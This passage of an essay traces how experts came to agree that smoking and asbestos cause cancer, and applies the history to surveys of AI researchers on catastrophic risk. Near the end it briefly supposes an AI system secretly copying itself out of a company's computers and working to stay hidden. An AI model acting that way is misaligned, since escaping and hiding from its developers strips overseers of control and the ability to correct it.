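Fisher also obtained Doll and Hill's original counts of which smokers inhaled. Doll and Hill had expected inhalers to have a higher risk of cancer, but the counts had not shown this. Among the men who smoked one to four cigarettes a day, 17 of the 38 non-inhalers were cancer patients. At the same rate, about 11 of the 24 inhalers would have been cancer patients, but only 7 were. Across all levels of smoking, Fisher expected about 445 cancer patients among the inhalers and found 399, a gap that chance would produce about one time in a hundred. He argued that anyone who inferred from these interviews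 that smoking causes cancer should also infer that inhaling protects against it, and he asked sarcastically why the researchers hadn't told the public so.

This was a serious objection because Doll and Hill's own data contradicted a prediction of their theory. But the objection relied on one study, and by 1964 researchers had found more lung cancer among smokers who inhaled than among those who didn't in almost every study with adequate data.

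Fisher did not accept the higher lung cancer rates among heavy smokers, or the lower rates among people who had quit, as separate evidence against cigarettes. He argued that if a gene caused both a craving for tobacco and lung cancer, people with the strongest craving would smoke most and get the disease most often, while those who found it easy to quit would get it less.

Fisher had more trouble with the rise in lung cancer over a few decades, which he admitted genes could not explain. He argued that smoking couldn't explain it either, because over the previous fifty years smoking had increased faster among women while lung cancer had increased faster among men. He overlooked that women had started far behind men and that lung cancer develops slowly. In 1955 about two thirds of American women had never smoked, compared with less than a quarter of men. Cigarettes could explain both the rise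 and the difference between smokers and non-smokers, whereas Fisher needed a separate cause for each.

### Berkson's suspicion of the studies

Berkson noticed that smokers in the big cohort studies died more often from a wide variety of diseases that nobody thought had the same cause. Links to so many unrelated diseases can be a sign that a study is flawed. Burney quotes Berkson's three alternative explanations: biases in the studies might have created the associations, non-smokers might be naturally robust and resistant to disease in general, or smoking might speed up ageing. The third would still make smoking harmful, though not in the way the cancer researchers believed.

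The way people joined the cohort studies could have biased the results, because members were volunteers or people who had chosen to reply to a letter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that smoking is harmless and that 20 of every 1,000 smokers and 20 of every 1,000 non-smokers are about to die. If 15 of the dying smokers join the study but only 5 of the dying non-smokers do, smokers will appear to die at about three times the rate of non-smokers.

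*Smoking and Lung Cancer: Recent Evidence and a Discussion of Some Questions* (1959), by the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues, including Hammond and Wynder, addresses such objections one by one. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) describes their answer to the objection about selection. The association with lung cancer was stronger later in the study than early on. If people who were already ill had joined in unequal numbers, the gap in death rates should have been widest at the start and shrunk as those people died.

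They had a simpler answer to the objection that smoking was linked to too many diseases. A world with one cause for each effect, they wrote, "would be easier to understand, but it obviously is not the kind we inhabit". Alberg, Shopland and Cummings (2014) quote this remark in *The 2014 Surgeon General's Report* as an early departure from the thinking of infectious disease researchers, who traced each disease to its own microbe. Cigarette smoke contains many substances, and the blood can carry them to many organs.

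The relative risks also varied too much between diseases for a general bias, or a general lack of robustness among smokers, to explain them well. In the cohort studies available by 1964, smokers died of lung cancer at nearly eleven times the rate of non-smokers, but of bladder cancer at about twice the rate. Berkson was right that smokers died more often from many diseases, but smoking caused a good number of them.

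### Hueper's case against industry

Hueper had spent much of his career on cancers caused by work, and he feared that the campaign against cigarettes would distract from them. He thought industrial exposure could explain why lung cancer was more common in men, who did most of the dangerous jobs, than in women, and more common in cities than in the countryside. At a national conference in 1958, the epidemiologist Thomas Mancuso argued that city dwellers had higher rates even after allowing for how much they smoked.

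Supporters of the pollution theory also had a kind of evidence that smoking researchers lacked. According to Parascandola, a 1962 government report described an experiment by Kotin in which animals that had caught influenza breathed treated petrol fumes and developed a lung cancer similar to the human one.

Hueper was right that polluted air and some industrial materials cause lung cancer, but wrong about their importance compared with cigarettes. Burney reported that cancer death rates in the largest cities were about twice those outside urban areas, a much smaller difference than the one between smokers and non-smokers.

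A study that Hammond began in 1959 dealt with pollution more directly. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, describe how he paired 36,975 men who smoked at least a pack a day with men who had never smoked regularly. He matched each pair on age, education, drinking habits, certain exposures at work, whether they lived in a city and many other characteristics. In 122 pairs, exactly one man died of lung cancer. He was the smoker in 110 of those pairs and the non-smoker in 12 (*Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies*, 2026).

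### How common a hidden cause would have to be

Researchers can't match people on a factor that nobody has measured, such as the gene Fisher proposed. Cornfield and his colleagues accepted that such a factor might exist and worked out how common it would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer.

Suppose smoking has no effect on lung cancer, and that some factor X causes the disease instead. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have X and p₀ the share of non-smokers who have it, with p₁ larger than p₀. People without X get lung cancer at a rate a, and people with X get it at k times that rate. The rates in the two groups are then

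smokers: a(1 − p₁) + kap₁ = a[1 + (k − 1)p₁]

non-smokers: a(1 − p₀) + kap₀ = a[1 + (k − 1)p₀]

Dividing the first by the second gives the relative risk that researchers would observe, R:

R = [1 + (k − 1)p₁] ÷ [1 + (k − 1)p₀]

This can never be larger than p₁ ÷ p₀. To see why, write the claim R < p₁ ÷ p₀ and multiply both sides by the two denominators:

p₀ + (k − 1)p₀p₁ < p₁ + (k − 1)p₀p₁

The second term is the same on both sides, so it cancels and leaves p₀ < p₁, the starting assumption. R equals p₁ ÷ p₀ only if nobody without X gets the disease. So if smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, and X is the whole explanation, X must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

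X must also be a powerful cause of cancer. Even if every smoker had X and no non-smoker did, smokers' relative risk would only be k, so k must be at least 9 too. In practice k must be larger, as the formula shows for some invented cases.

| Non-smokers with X | Smokers with X | How much X must multiply the risk to give R = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 21 times |
| 5% | 90% | 19 times |
| 5% | 50% | 161 times |
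| 20% | 100% | Impossible |

The last row is impossible because X is only five times as common among smokers. Any factor shared by more than one in nine non-smokers also fails, since nine times that share would be more than 100% of smokers. City air therefore cannot be a complete explanation, because far more than one in nine non-smokers lived in cities.

*Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) makes the test stricter by combining the two conditions. In Hammond and Horn's study, the relative risk was 10.73. A factor that was 10.73 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk by 10.73 could produce a relative risk of at most about 5.6. Both figures would have to be about 21 to explain the whole result.

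Schield (1999), in *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions*, thinks this meant critics had to do more than say that association doesn't prove causation, which anyone can say of any study. After 1959, a critic of the smoking studies had to suggest a factor at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and at least 60 times as common among the heaviest smokers, whose risk was about 60 times that of non-smokers. Schield says that Fisher never replied. The twin data did not help Fisher, because they showed how often twins differed in their smoking habits, not how common any gene was among smokers.

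Geneticists have since found variants of the kind Fisher proposed. These variants, on chromosome 15, affect both how people smoke and their risk of lung cancer at a given level of smoking. Zhang and Small report that people with two copies have about 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer of people with none, an effect much too weak to account for a ninefold difference.

### What the inequality leaves open

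The inequality doesn't prove that smoking causes cancer, because a strong enough factor could exist without anyone having thought of it. The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, whom Schield quotes in an editorial on Cornfield, stresses that the 1959 argument was only that likely candidates are hard to find when the relative risk is so large.

Even a large effect can come from a confounder. Zhang and Small compare smoking with a 1976 study in which 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 210 days on average, while 1,000 similar patients who didn't take it lived about 50. Randomised trials later found no benefit. Doctors had apparently classed the vitamin patients as terminal much earlier in their illness, so those patients would have lived longer anyway. The researchers hadn't measured this obvious confounder.

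The calculation also assumes that the difference is real and addresses only its cause, so it can't rule out the selection that worried Berkson or Fisher's suggestion that early cancer makes people smoke. Fisher's suggestion was implausible anyway, because most smokers had started decades before they fell ill. A weaker factor could still explain part of the difference. If genes accounted for a 1.5-fold difference, for example, smoking would multiply the risk by six instead of nine.

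The inequality rules out far fewer confounders for diseases less closely linked to smoking. Smokers had about twice the risk of bladder cancer that nonsmokers had, so a confounder would need to be only about twice as common among smokers to explain the difference. This helps explain why experts agreed about lung cancer first.

### The official statements

While Fisher and Berkson were publishing their objections, committees were reaching the opposite conclusion. In 1956 the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and two government institutes set up a study group, which met for six two-day conferences. In June 1957 the group said it was "beyond reasonable doubt" that smoking was a cause of the rapid increase in the most common type of lung cancer. It thought the evidence was good enough to begin considering public health measures. The same month, the British Medical Research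 Council said the most reasonable interpretation of the evidence was that smoking directly caused lung cancer.

Burney made his first statement on 12 July 1957, though the National Library of Medicine dates it a month earlier. He said the weight of the evidence increasingly pointed to "excessive" smoking as one cause of lung cancer. A few weeks later, a radio interviewer asked Burney, a pipe smoker, whether people should quit, and he said no.

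He went further in a November 1959 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, calling smoking the principal cause of the increase in lung cancer. He wrote that nobody had shown any filter to make cigarettes materially safer, and that the best way to reduce the risk was to stop smoking. Two weeks later an editorial in the same journal replied that neither side had enough evidence to justify an all-or-nothing position. A doctor who read both would reasonably have concluded that the medical profession was still undecided.

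In 1962 a committee of the Royal College of Physicians in London concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer and bronchitis and probably contribute to heart disease.

These statements were less independent than they look. Abraham Lilienfeld and Michael Shimkin belonged to the 1957 study group and were also among Cornfield's co-authors in 1959. Hammond and Wynder, two other co-authors, were defending their own research. All were leading specialists, but a doubter could say that the same people were repeating their own conclusions.

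Officials also agreed that smoking caused lung cancer before they agreed on how many cases it caused. In 1961, four health organisations asked President Kennedy for a commission on smoking. Government health leaders advised him to do no more than keep studying the problem, saying that experts still disagreed about how much lung cancer was due to smoking.

### The 1964 committee

Kennedy put off answering when a reporter asked him about the British report at a press conference in 1962. Two weeks later the new Surgeon General, Luther Terry, announced that he would appoint a committee of experts to review all the evidence on smoking and health.

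Terry took care to choose people neither side could dismiss. Government agencies, medical bodies and the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette companies' lobbying organisation, drew up a list of more than 150 scientists and doctors. Each organisation could strike out any name without giving a reason. Anyone who had taken a public position on smoking was excluded, which ruled out Hammond, Wynder and the other researchers whose work was in dispute. At least one member had to be someone the industry had recommended, and two were.

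The committee's ten members included specialists in surgery, pathology, chemistry, pharmacology and lung disease. Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta (2006), in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, note that it had only one epidemiologist and one statistician, although most of the evidence was epidemiological. Alberg and colleagues add that both men were heavy smokers. Such a committee was unlikely to exaggerate the case against cigarettes, so its verdict persuaded people who might have discounted an announcement by the American Cancer Society.

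From November 1962, the members met in secret at the National Library of Medicine. With help from more than 150 consultants, they reviewed over 7,000 articles, including 29 case-control studies of lung cancer and seven cohort studies. They rejected two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no extra deaths among tobacco workers. Those studies compared workers, who have to be fairly healthy to hold a job, with the general population, and had no record of who smoked.

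Before judging the evidence, they agreed on five criteria for deciding whether an association was causal:

- Consistency, meaning that different studies find the same association.
- Strength, meaning a large relative risk.
- Specificity, meaning that the exposure is linked to this disease in particular.
- Timing, meaning that the exposure comes before the disease.
- Coherence, meaning that the association fits other facts, such as death rates over time, the effect of heavier smoking and changes in smokers' tissue.

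Parascandola and colleagues compared how the committee applied these criteria to four cancers. The cohort figures here come from the committee's report, but Parascandola and colleagues calculated the odds ratios later from the case-control studies.

| Cancer | Odds ratio in case-control studies | Relative risk in cohort studies | Did the committee call smoking a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 5.4 | 10.8 | Yes |
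| Larynx | 4.5 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Oesophagus | 2.4 | 3.4 | No |
| Bladder | 2.3 | 1.9 | No |

The members seem to have given most weight to strength and coherence. They applied their own rules unevenly, mentioning timing and specificity only for lung cancer. They also didn't insist on animal evidence, since ten attempts to produce lung tumours with tobacco smoke or tar had failed or given doubtful results.

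Their caution led them to miss real dangers. Scientists now accept that smoking causes all four cancers. The 1982 Surgeon General's report added cancer of the oesophagus but still left out bladder cancer. In this case, an official panel's omission of a disease was poor evidence that smoking didn't cause it.

Terry released the report on Saturday 11 January 1964, choosing a Saturday to limit the effect on the stock market. The committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and far outweighs all other factors, and that the more limited evidence on women pointed the same way. It also found that smokers had a death rate 70% higher than non-smokers, and that smoking was the most important cause of chronic bronchitis. It classed the tobacco habit as habituation rather than addiction. Its only conclusion about air pollution was that city life or industry might have some remaining influence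 on lung cancer. None of the ten members wrote a dissenting report.

### How many experts agreed, and when

The date of the consensus depends on whose agreement counts. Official bodies of specialists agreed by 1957, and a committee of outsiders agreed with them by 1964.

Ordinary doctors took longer to be convinced. The historian Robert Proctor describes a 1960 poll by the American Cancer Society in which only about a third of American doctors called smoking a major cause of lung cancer. The rest would have included any doctors who were undecided or thought smoking was a minor cause, but doctors were still much less convinced than the people who had spent years on the evidence. In 1962, Terry gave a significant shift in medical opinion against smoking as one of his reasons for a new review.

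Shwed and Bearman's citation method gives an even later date. It measures modularity, the share of citations that stay inside a camp minus the share expected if authors cited at random. With two camps of equal size, about half of random citations would stay inside. If 90% do, modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the literature is deeply divided. If only 55% do, it is 0.05, and the literature is barely divided. The citation data described on Grantome still showed heavy dispute about smoking in the 1970s, probably over safer cigarettes. Because the method can't identify what scientists are divided about, it's a poor way to date agreement on the narrow question of whether smoking causes lung cancer.

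Doctors had several reasons to lag behind the specialists. Their training was based largely on the study of infections, where a scientist proved a cause by isolating a microbe and producing the disease with it in a laboratory. Cigarettes did not meet that standard, because most smokers never got lung cancer, some non-smokers did, and animals that breathed smoke did not develop lung tumours. Parascandola and colleagues also note that the new statistical methods were unfamiliar to scientists in other fields.

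A doctor could learn little about smoking and lung cancer from his own patients. In Hammond and Horn's study, about 127 of every 100,000 men who smoked only cigarettes died of lung cancer each year. At that rate, a doctor with 150 such patients would have seen about one lung cancer death among them every five years. Since most men smoked, he would have had few non-smokers to compare them with. Doctors also read the same newspapers as everyone else, which often gave the cigarette companies' reply equal space.

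This is a reason to be careful with polls of AI researchers, many of whom may not have studied catastrophic risk. But the doctors were lagging behind specialists who had large studies and mostly agreed, whereas specialists in AI risk have reached no such agreement.

The 1964 report helped close the gap. Terry sent copies to doctors across the country within days, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *The Landmark 1964 Surgeon General's Report on Smoking and Health*. By 1968, 78% of Americans believed smoking causes cancer, up from 44% ten years earlier.

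Some critics never changed their minds. The same centre notes in *Diagnosis* (2022) that Berkson, who died in 1982, still rejected the evidence after the report came out. Twenty years after the report, critics with tobacco industry funding were still publicly disputing the criteria the committee used.

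## How agreement about asbestos formed, one disease at a time

Over more than sixty years, researchers linked asbestos to scarring of the lungs, then to lung cancer, then to mesothelioma. For most of that time, specialists agreed about one disease while they were still arguing about another or had not yet thought of it. Experts could therefore be said to have agreed that asbestos was dangerous in 1930, 1955 or 1965, depending on the disease. No single committee answered the main question about asbestos, as one did for smoking in the Surgeon General's 1964 report.

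### Scarring of the lungs

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, warned in an official report that asbestos dust was harming workers. Other inspectors raised the problem again in the following years, but doctors had very few cases to show them. Merewether and Price (1930), in *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression*, say that until 1928 the government's Factory Department knew of only two deaths that experts had blamed on asbestos. A patient of Dr Montague Murray died in 1900, and a patient described by the pathologist William Cooke died in 1924. The second patient also had tuberculosis, which can scar the lungs too, so it was hard to tell how much damage the asbestos had done. Cooke later named the disease asbestosis.

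The Factory Department had already surveyed the industry in 1910–11 and missed the hazard, finding no evidence of a serious danger. In 1912 a professor in Sheffield made guinea pigs breathe asbestos dust and found only mild scarring.

The accepted theory of dust disease also misled doctors. They knew that free silica, the main ingredient of sand, scarred the lungs of miners and quarrymen. They had not seen the same damage in industries where the silica was chemically combined with metals, as it is in asbestos. *Too little too late*, an article on the British asbestos rules of 1931, lists this focus on free silica among the reasons for the delay. Citing a 1928 official report, it adds that inspectors had spent years pressing factories to install ventilation and had probably prevented some of the early cases that would have alerted them.

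In February 1928 an asbestos worker was hospitalized with severe lung scarring, and this time investigators could rule out tuberculosis and other dusts. The government had to find out whether the case was isolated. Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, examined 374 workers and excluded 11 whose earlier jobs in other dusty trades might have harmed them. The remaining 363 were among the roughly 2,200 people in Britain who worked every day with almost pure asbestos. He found definite scarring in 95 of the 363.

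| Years employed | Workers examined | Workers with scarring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

The figure of "one in four" in a later summary by David Ozonoff describes this sample, not the whole industry. Merewether had deliberately picked long-serving workers, who were rare. In the factories where he and Price counted everyone, 483 of 775 workers had been there less than five years. Applying the rates in the table to those 775, they estimated that slightly fewer than one in eight had the disease. That estimate was probably too low, because all but one of the people Merewether examined were at work that day, and anyone too ill to work would already have left.

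Dustier jobs were also more dangerous. Among people employed for 10 to 14 years, 2 of 30 spinners had scarring, compared with 22 of 45 workers in dustier jobs such as carding and weaving. Age and sex made no difference. It is hard to think of a hidden factor that would explain why no one had scarring in their first five years, most people had it after twenty, and weavers developed it sooner than spinners.

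This report came thirty-two years after Deane's warning, but British officials accepted its result almost at once and made rules the next year. Ozonoff notes that the report also predicted danger wherever people raised asbestos dust, including in shipbuilding.

### Lung cancer

In 1935 two American doctors, Kenneth Lynch and W. A. Smith, reported lung cancer in a man who had severe asbestosis. One case could easily have been a coincidence, and their report attracted little attention, as Doll (1975) recalls in *Pott and the prospects for prevention*, a lecture on how doctors discovered the occupational causes of cancer.

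In 1938, three German papers and an Austrian review reported evidence of a link between asbestos and lung cancer, according to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*. The pathologists Martin Nordmann and Adolf Sorge thought that about 12% of people with asbestosis might develop lung cancer, and produced lung tumours in mice that breathed white asbestos. On 29 January 1943, the German government made lung cancer a compensable disease for workers who also had asbestosis. Kazan-Allen, in *Asbestos and Lung Cancer*, calls this the first time any government acknowledged the link.

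Scientists elsewhere were still undecided several years later. In *Carcinoma and Asbestosis of the Lung*, Owen (1951) attributed "differences of opinion" on the question to the small number of asbestos workers and published cases. He added a case of his own, a ship's steward aged 39. The man would have been counted as an ordinary lung cancer patient, but doctors looking for cancer cells in material from his airways happened to notice the tiny yellowish rods that form around asbestos fibres in the lung. He turned out to have spent twelve months in a London asbestos factory twenty years earlier.

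British pathologists did have some figures by then, from post-mortems on people with dust diseases. Doll gives the following shares found to have lung cancer.

| Source | People with asbestosis | People with silicosis |
|---|---|---|
| Merewether, 1949 | 13.2% (31 of 235) | 1.3% (91 of 6,884) |
| Gloyne, 1951 | 14.1% | 6.9% |

The two series have similar figures for asbestosis but different ones for silicosis, the scarring that free silica causes. By Merewether's figures, lung cancer was ten times as common in the asbestos workers as in the silicosis patients, but by Gloyne's it was only twice as common. Post-mortems are also a poor basis for such comparisons because, as Doll points out in discussing iron miners, a man is more likely to have one if his widow may receive compensation.

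A cohort study avoids this problem, and Doll published one in 1955. He took 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years in the dusty parts of an asbestos factory and compared their deaths with those expected from the death rates of all men. Thirty-nine had died, against 15.4 expected, and eleven of those deaths were from lung cancer, against 0.8 expected.

If the men had faced only the ordinary risk, the chance of eleven or more such deaths would have been about one in a billion. The size of the increase in risk is much less certain. Eleven deaths is nearly 14 times the expected 0.8, but with so few deaths the true ratio could reasonably be anywhere from about 7 to 25. Doll later put it at ten.

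He did not adjust for smoking, a reasonable concern in 1955, but smoking could not have explained the result. If smokers had ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, all 113 men smoked, and only half of other men did, the asbestos workers would have had 1.8 times the usual risk. With a non-smoker's risk set at 1, the general population would average (10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5, and 10 ÷ 5.5 is about 1.8. Well over half of British men actually smoked, so smoking could have explained even less.

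All eleven men with lung cancer also had asbestosis, so it remained unclear whether the scarring had led to the cancer. If so, dust levels low enough to prevent asbestosis would also prevent the cancer.

Doll says that his study "finally proved" the relationship, but not everyone thought so at the time. The Industrial Hygiene Foundation's *An Epidemiological Study of Lung Cancer in Asbestos Miners* (1957) was a report to the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association. The foundation's researchers published a version in 1958, which concluded that the miners had no more lung cancer than comparable people. The sponsor had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and a study of miners is reassuring only if it follows them for decades, whoever sponsors it.

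### Mesothelioma

The third disease was mesothelioma, a tumour so rare that some leading pathologists denied it existed and thought every apparent case had spread from a cancer elsewhere in the body. Its discovery began in Kimberley, South Africa, where a doctor named C. A. Sleggs was treating people for what looked like tuberculosis of the lining of the lungs. According to Doll, Sleggs noticed that some of them did not respond to the drugs, and that they had all come to the hospital from the same direction. Biopsies showed mesothelioma.

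Sleggs, the pathologist J. C. Wagner and the surgeon Paul Marchand collected 33 cases in four years. *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) reports that a Johannesburg bureau and the country's medical research institute had diagnosed no other case among 10,000 lungs in five years. The three suspected asbestos, partly because Wagner had found it in the first patient's lungs. At first their suspicion did not fit the patients' jobs, because none of the patients was working in an asbestos mine. They included housewives, farmers, a water bailiff, an insurance agent and an accountant.

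The team then asked where the patients had lived as children. The accountant had played on the mining district's waste dumps before leaving at the age of seven. A social worker had lived in the district until she was five and later worked as a clerk in an asbestos warehouse. In all, 28 of the 33 had some connection with the Cape asbestos field. Something else in the district, such as another mineral, could still have been responsible. Four patients helped to answer this because they had apparently never been there but had worked with asbestos elsewhere. Two had lagged locomotive boilers with it, one had lagged steam pipes, and one had made fireproof clothing during the war. The family of the remaining patient denied any exposure.

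Wagner and colleagues wrote that the evidence from tissue was "not conclusive" because, although lung tissue was available from only ten patients, they had found signs of asbestosis in only eight. For the other 25 they had life histories. They also acknowledged that they had examined the lungs of 20 miners from the same asbestos field without finding a mesothelioma, and that none had been found around the asbestos mines of the Transvaal. They suggested that not enough time had passed, since the tumour seemed to take 20 to 40 years or more to appear. By the end of June 1960 they had 47 cases, of which 45 had a possible link with blue asbestos.

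The paper had no controls, so it did not show how many healthy people from the district had also played on the dumps. Newhouse and Thompson (1965), in *Mesothelioma of Pleura and Peritoneum Following Exposure to Asbestos*, compared the histories of 76 mesothelioma patients in London, where a factory used blue asbestos, with those of 76 other hospital patients. Forty of the mesothelioma patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, compared with nine of the others, an odds ratio of about 8. Among patients with neither exposure, those with mesothelioma were more likely to have lived near an asbestos factory. The final illness began 16 to 55 years after first exposure.

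Researchers became convinced about mesothelioma much faster than they had about lung cancer. Nine years passed between Wagner's first case in 1956 and the London study, compared with twenty between Lynch and Smith's case and Doll's cohort. This was probably mainly because mesothelioma has so few other causes. A doctor who sees three cases of a very rare disease will start asking what the patients have in common, whereas lung cancer in 1950 was common and becoming more so. In his lecture, Doll lists several occupational cancers that a clinician first suspected after only two or three cases, nearly always because the disease was rare.

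### The insulation workers

Most of this evidence came from people who worked in asbestos factories or lived near mines. Far more people handled asbestos on building sites and in shipyards, often for only part of the day, so it was possible to believe they were safe. In 1964 Irving Selikoff, Jacob Churg and Cuyler Hammond tested that belief using the records of insulation workers' unions in New York and New Jersey. Hammond had already run the American Cancer Society's cohort study of cigarettes. Garfinkel (1984), in *Asbestos historical perspective*, presents their work as a model of how to uncover a workplace hazard.

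The union records were valuable because insulation workers moved between employers, and no company would have known what became of them. The team followed 632 men who had joined the trade before 1943 and traced them to the end of 1962. Forty-five had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, nearly seven times the 6.6 expected. Four deaths in the group were from mesothelioma, far more than would be expected among 632 men from the general population. Twelve men had died of asbestosis.

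In October of that year the New York Academy of Sciences held a conference where researchers from several countries compared results. British government figures presented there showed lung cancer increasing among asbestos workers, much of it in trades such as insulation. The international consensus that asbestos causes all three diseases can reasonably be dated to about this point.

The insulation study also found that 29 of the men had died of cancers of the stomach, colon or rectum, against 9.4 expected. Sixty years later, scientists still regard the evidence that asbestos causes these cancers as limited. The same researchers drew both findings from the same men, and an outsider in 1964 would have had trouble telling which one would last.

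### Why agreement took so long

Philip Enterline's 1991 paper *Changing attitudes and opinions regarding asbestos and cancer* covers the years 1934 to 1965. The same journal published two responses in 1992, a letter from Ehrlich and Myers of the University of Cape Town and a comment, *Asbestos and cancer 1934–1965*, whose subtitle is a question about what happened thereafter. Opinion on whether asbestos causes lung cancer changed at different times in different countries. The German government accepted the link in 1943. The decisive British study came out in 1955, and the American one in 1964.

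The war explains part of the gap, as it does for the German research on smoking, but not all of it, because foreign scientists could read the German papers afterwards. Kazan-Allen notes that Doll cited one in 1955. German officials also had less proof than Doll later provided. They decided that case reports, post-mortems and mouse studies were enough to justify compensating workers who already had asbestosis, a decision that would have cost fairly little if it was wrong.

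Latency was the most serious obstacle to agreement. Only 41 of the 775 workers Merewether and Price counted had been in the trade for fifteen years or more. The inspectors who found no serious hazard in 1910–11 probably saw a workforce in which hardly anyone had been exposed long enough to be visibly ill. Cancer takes even longer to appear. Kennaway and Kennaway, in *A Further Study of the Incidence of Cancer of the Lung*, give 15 years as the average employment of people who died of asbestosis in England and Wales between 1939 and 1944, compared with 34 years for silicosis. In the dustiest factories, scarring may have killed many workers before a tumour had time to develop.

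The same figures show how few people with asbestosis there were to study. In those six years, 75 people in England and Wales died of asbestosis, compared with 2,699 of silicosis. By 1955, according to a count by Doll that Wagner and colleagues quote, doctors around the world had published only 61 cases of lung cancer in people with asbestosis. Doll and Hill's first smoking study alone had 709 lung cancer patients.

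Smoking made those cases harder to interpret. It was causing a steep rise in lung cancer, so a pathologist who found a tumour in an asbestos worker could attribute it to whatever was causing the general rise. Only a comparison of death rates could separate the effects of asbestos from those of smoking, and hardly anyone had the records to do that.

The field also had very few researchers. Merewether led the inquiry of 1930 and was still supplying the key figures in 1949. S. R. Gloyne was studying asbestos fibres in lungs by 1930 and published his post-mortem series in 1951. Asbestos companies employed or paid many of the other people with access to workers and their records, and kept some unwelcome findings from being published. A poll of doctors about asbestos and cancer in 1940 would have been almost worthless, because almost none of them would have seen a case of asbestosis.

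### The dispute about white asbestos

Asbestos is a commercial name for several minerals. Blue asbestos (crocidolite) and brown asbestos (amosite) have straight, needle-like fibres that stay in the lungs for a very long time. White asbestos (chrysotile) has curly fibres that break up and clear more quickly, and it makes up most of the asbestos ever used. After 1960, producers of white asbestos could argue that blue asbestos had caused the South African mesotheliomas, and that people could use white asbestos safely if they controlled the dust.

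This argument could never be made about scarring, because Merewether and Price had found no sign that one variety was more harmful than another at the same concentration. It was also weak for lung cancer. Managers and medical officers at two factories that accounted for most of the British cases told Wagner they thought the workers had mainly handled white asbestos, though Wagner and colleagues could not rule out some exposure to blue.

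The types of asbestos differ most in their risk of mesothelioma. In 2000 John Hodgson and Andrew Darnton, two British government statisticians, compared the available cohorts and estimated that, for the same exposure, brown asbestos carries 100 times the mesothelioma risk of white asbestos, and blue asbestos 500 times. These estimates still leave some risk from white asbestos. Lemen (2004) argues that scientists established long ago that white asbestos can cause mesothelioma, and that many government bodies reviewed the evidence over thirty years and concluded that every type of fibre can.

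The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, takes the same position. It classifies all forms of asbestos as carcinogenic to humans and holds that they cause mesothelioma and cancers of the lung, larynx and ovary. But its categories rank the strength of the evidence that a substance can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes, so someone who accepts the ratio of 1 to 500 can also accept the classification. The remaining disagreement is about the size of the risk and whether builders will, in practice, keep the dust down when they cut up an old roof.

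The largest recent body of evidence comes from Asbest, a Russian town with one of the world's biggest chrysotile mines. *Cause-specific mortality among workers in asbestos mining and enrichment factories* (2025) compares death rates among the mine's workers with those of the surrounding region. Men with the highest total exposure to dust had significantly more lung cancer. But overall, the workers died at a lower rate than the region's population, and they showed no increase in cancers of the larynx, ovary or stomach.

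Either side can find support in this study. The researchers acknowledge that the lower overall death rate is probably misleading, because the mine hires healthy people and gives them regular medical checks. The same bias could hide a modest increase in a particular cancer. Before 1975, men in the factories had more lung cancer than the other male workers. This difference disappeared among men hired later, which the researchers attribute to better dust control. This is the study's best evidence for controlled use. But the men hired later have also had less time to fall ill, and Russian law prevents outsiders from checking the raw data.

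Governments are also still divided. In 2025 the members of the Rotterdam Convention again failed to agree to list white asbestos. Under this treaty, exporters must get an importing country's consent before shipping a listed substance. Every member must accept a listing, so a few producing countries can block one. The failure to list white asbestos is therefore weak evidence about what scientists think.

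### What asbestos suggests that smoking does not

The history of asbestos is a reason to consider each danger from AI separately, rather than treat AI risk as a single question that experts argue about and then settle, as one might from the example of smoking alone. AI researchers could agree that AI helps people make biological weapons and still disagree widely about whether anyone will lose control of an AI system. An average p(doom) would hide this. Agreement on the first danger would also be little evidence for the second. Similarly, the 1930 inquiry showed beyond reasonable doubt that asbestos scars the lungs, but nobody could have deduced from it that asbestos also causes mesothelioma.

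Early warnings about asbestos have a better record than those about smoking, where large studies persuaded the main researchers. Deane, Lynch and Smith, and Sleggs were all correct, based on only a few cases. They did have actual cases, but even warnings based on real deaths can fail to hold up, as with the excess of stomach and bowel cancers among the insulation workers.

Conditions also changed faster than evidence accumulated. Many of the men in Doll's 1955 study had started work before the 1931 rules, so he was measuring the effect of dust levels that factories had since reduced. His result could not show how dangerous the newer conditions were, and researchers had to wait another twenty years to find out. AI developers replace their systems within months, so an experiment on one model may be out of date before other researchers have finished checking it, even if AI's harms do not take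 decades to appear.

Most of the failures AI researchers record today have several possible explanations, such as poor instructions or an artificial test, just as a lung tumour in 1950 could have had several causes. The contrast between lung cancer and mesothelioma suggests that a few incidents with hardly any innocent explanation, such as an AI system secretly copying itself out of a company's computers and working to stay hidden, might persuade more sceptics than thousands of ambiguous ones.

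## How far AI experts disagree

Doctors identified the dangers of asbestos one disease at a time, whereas people who survey AI experts usually ask for a single probability covering every way AI could cause a catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. These two estimates don't show how many experts hold similar views, so several teams have surveyed larger groups.

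### The 2022 tournament

The widest range comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest between AI experts and superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile of their answers was about one in a million and the 95th percentile was 37%, nearly 400,000 times as high.

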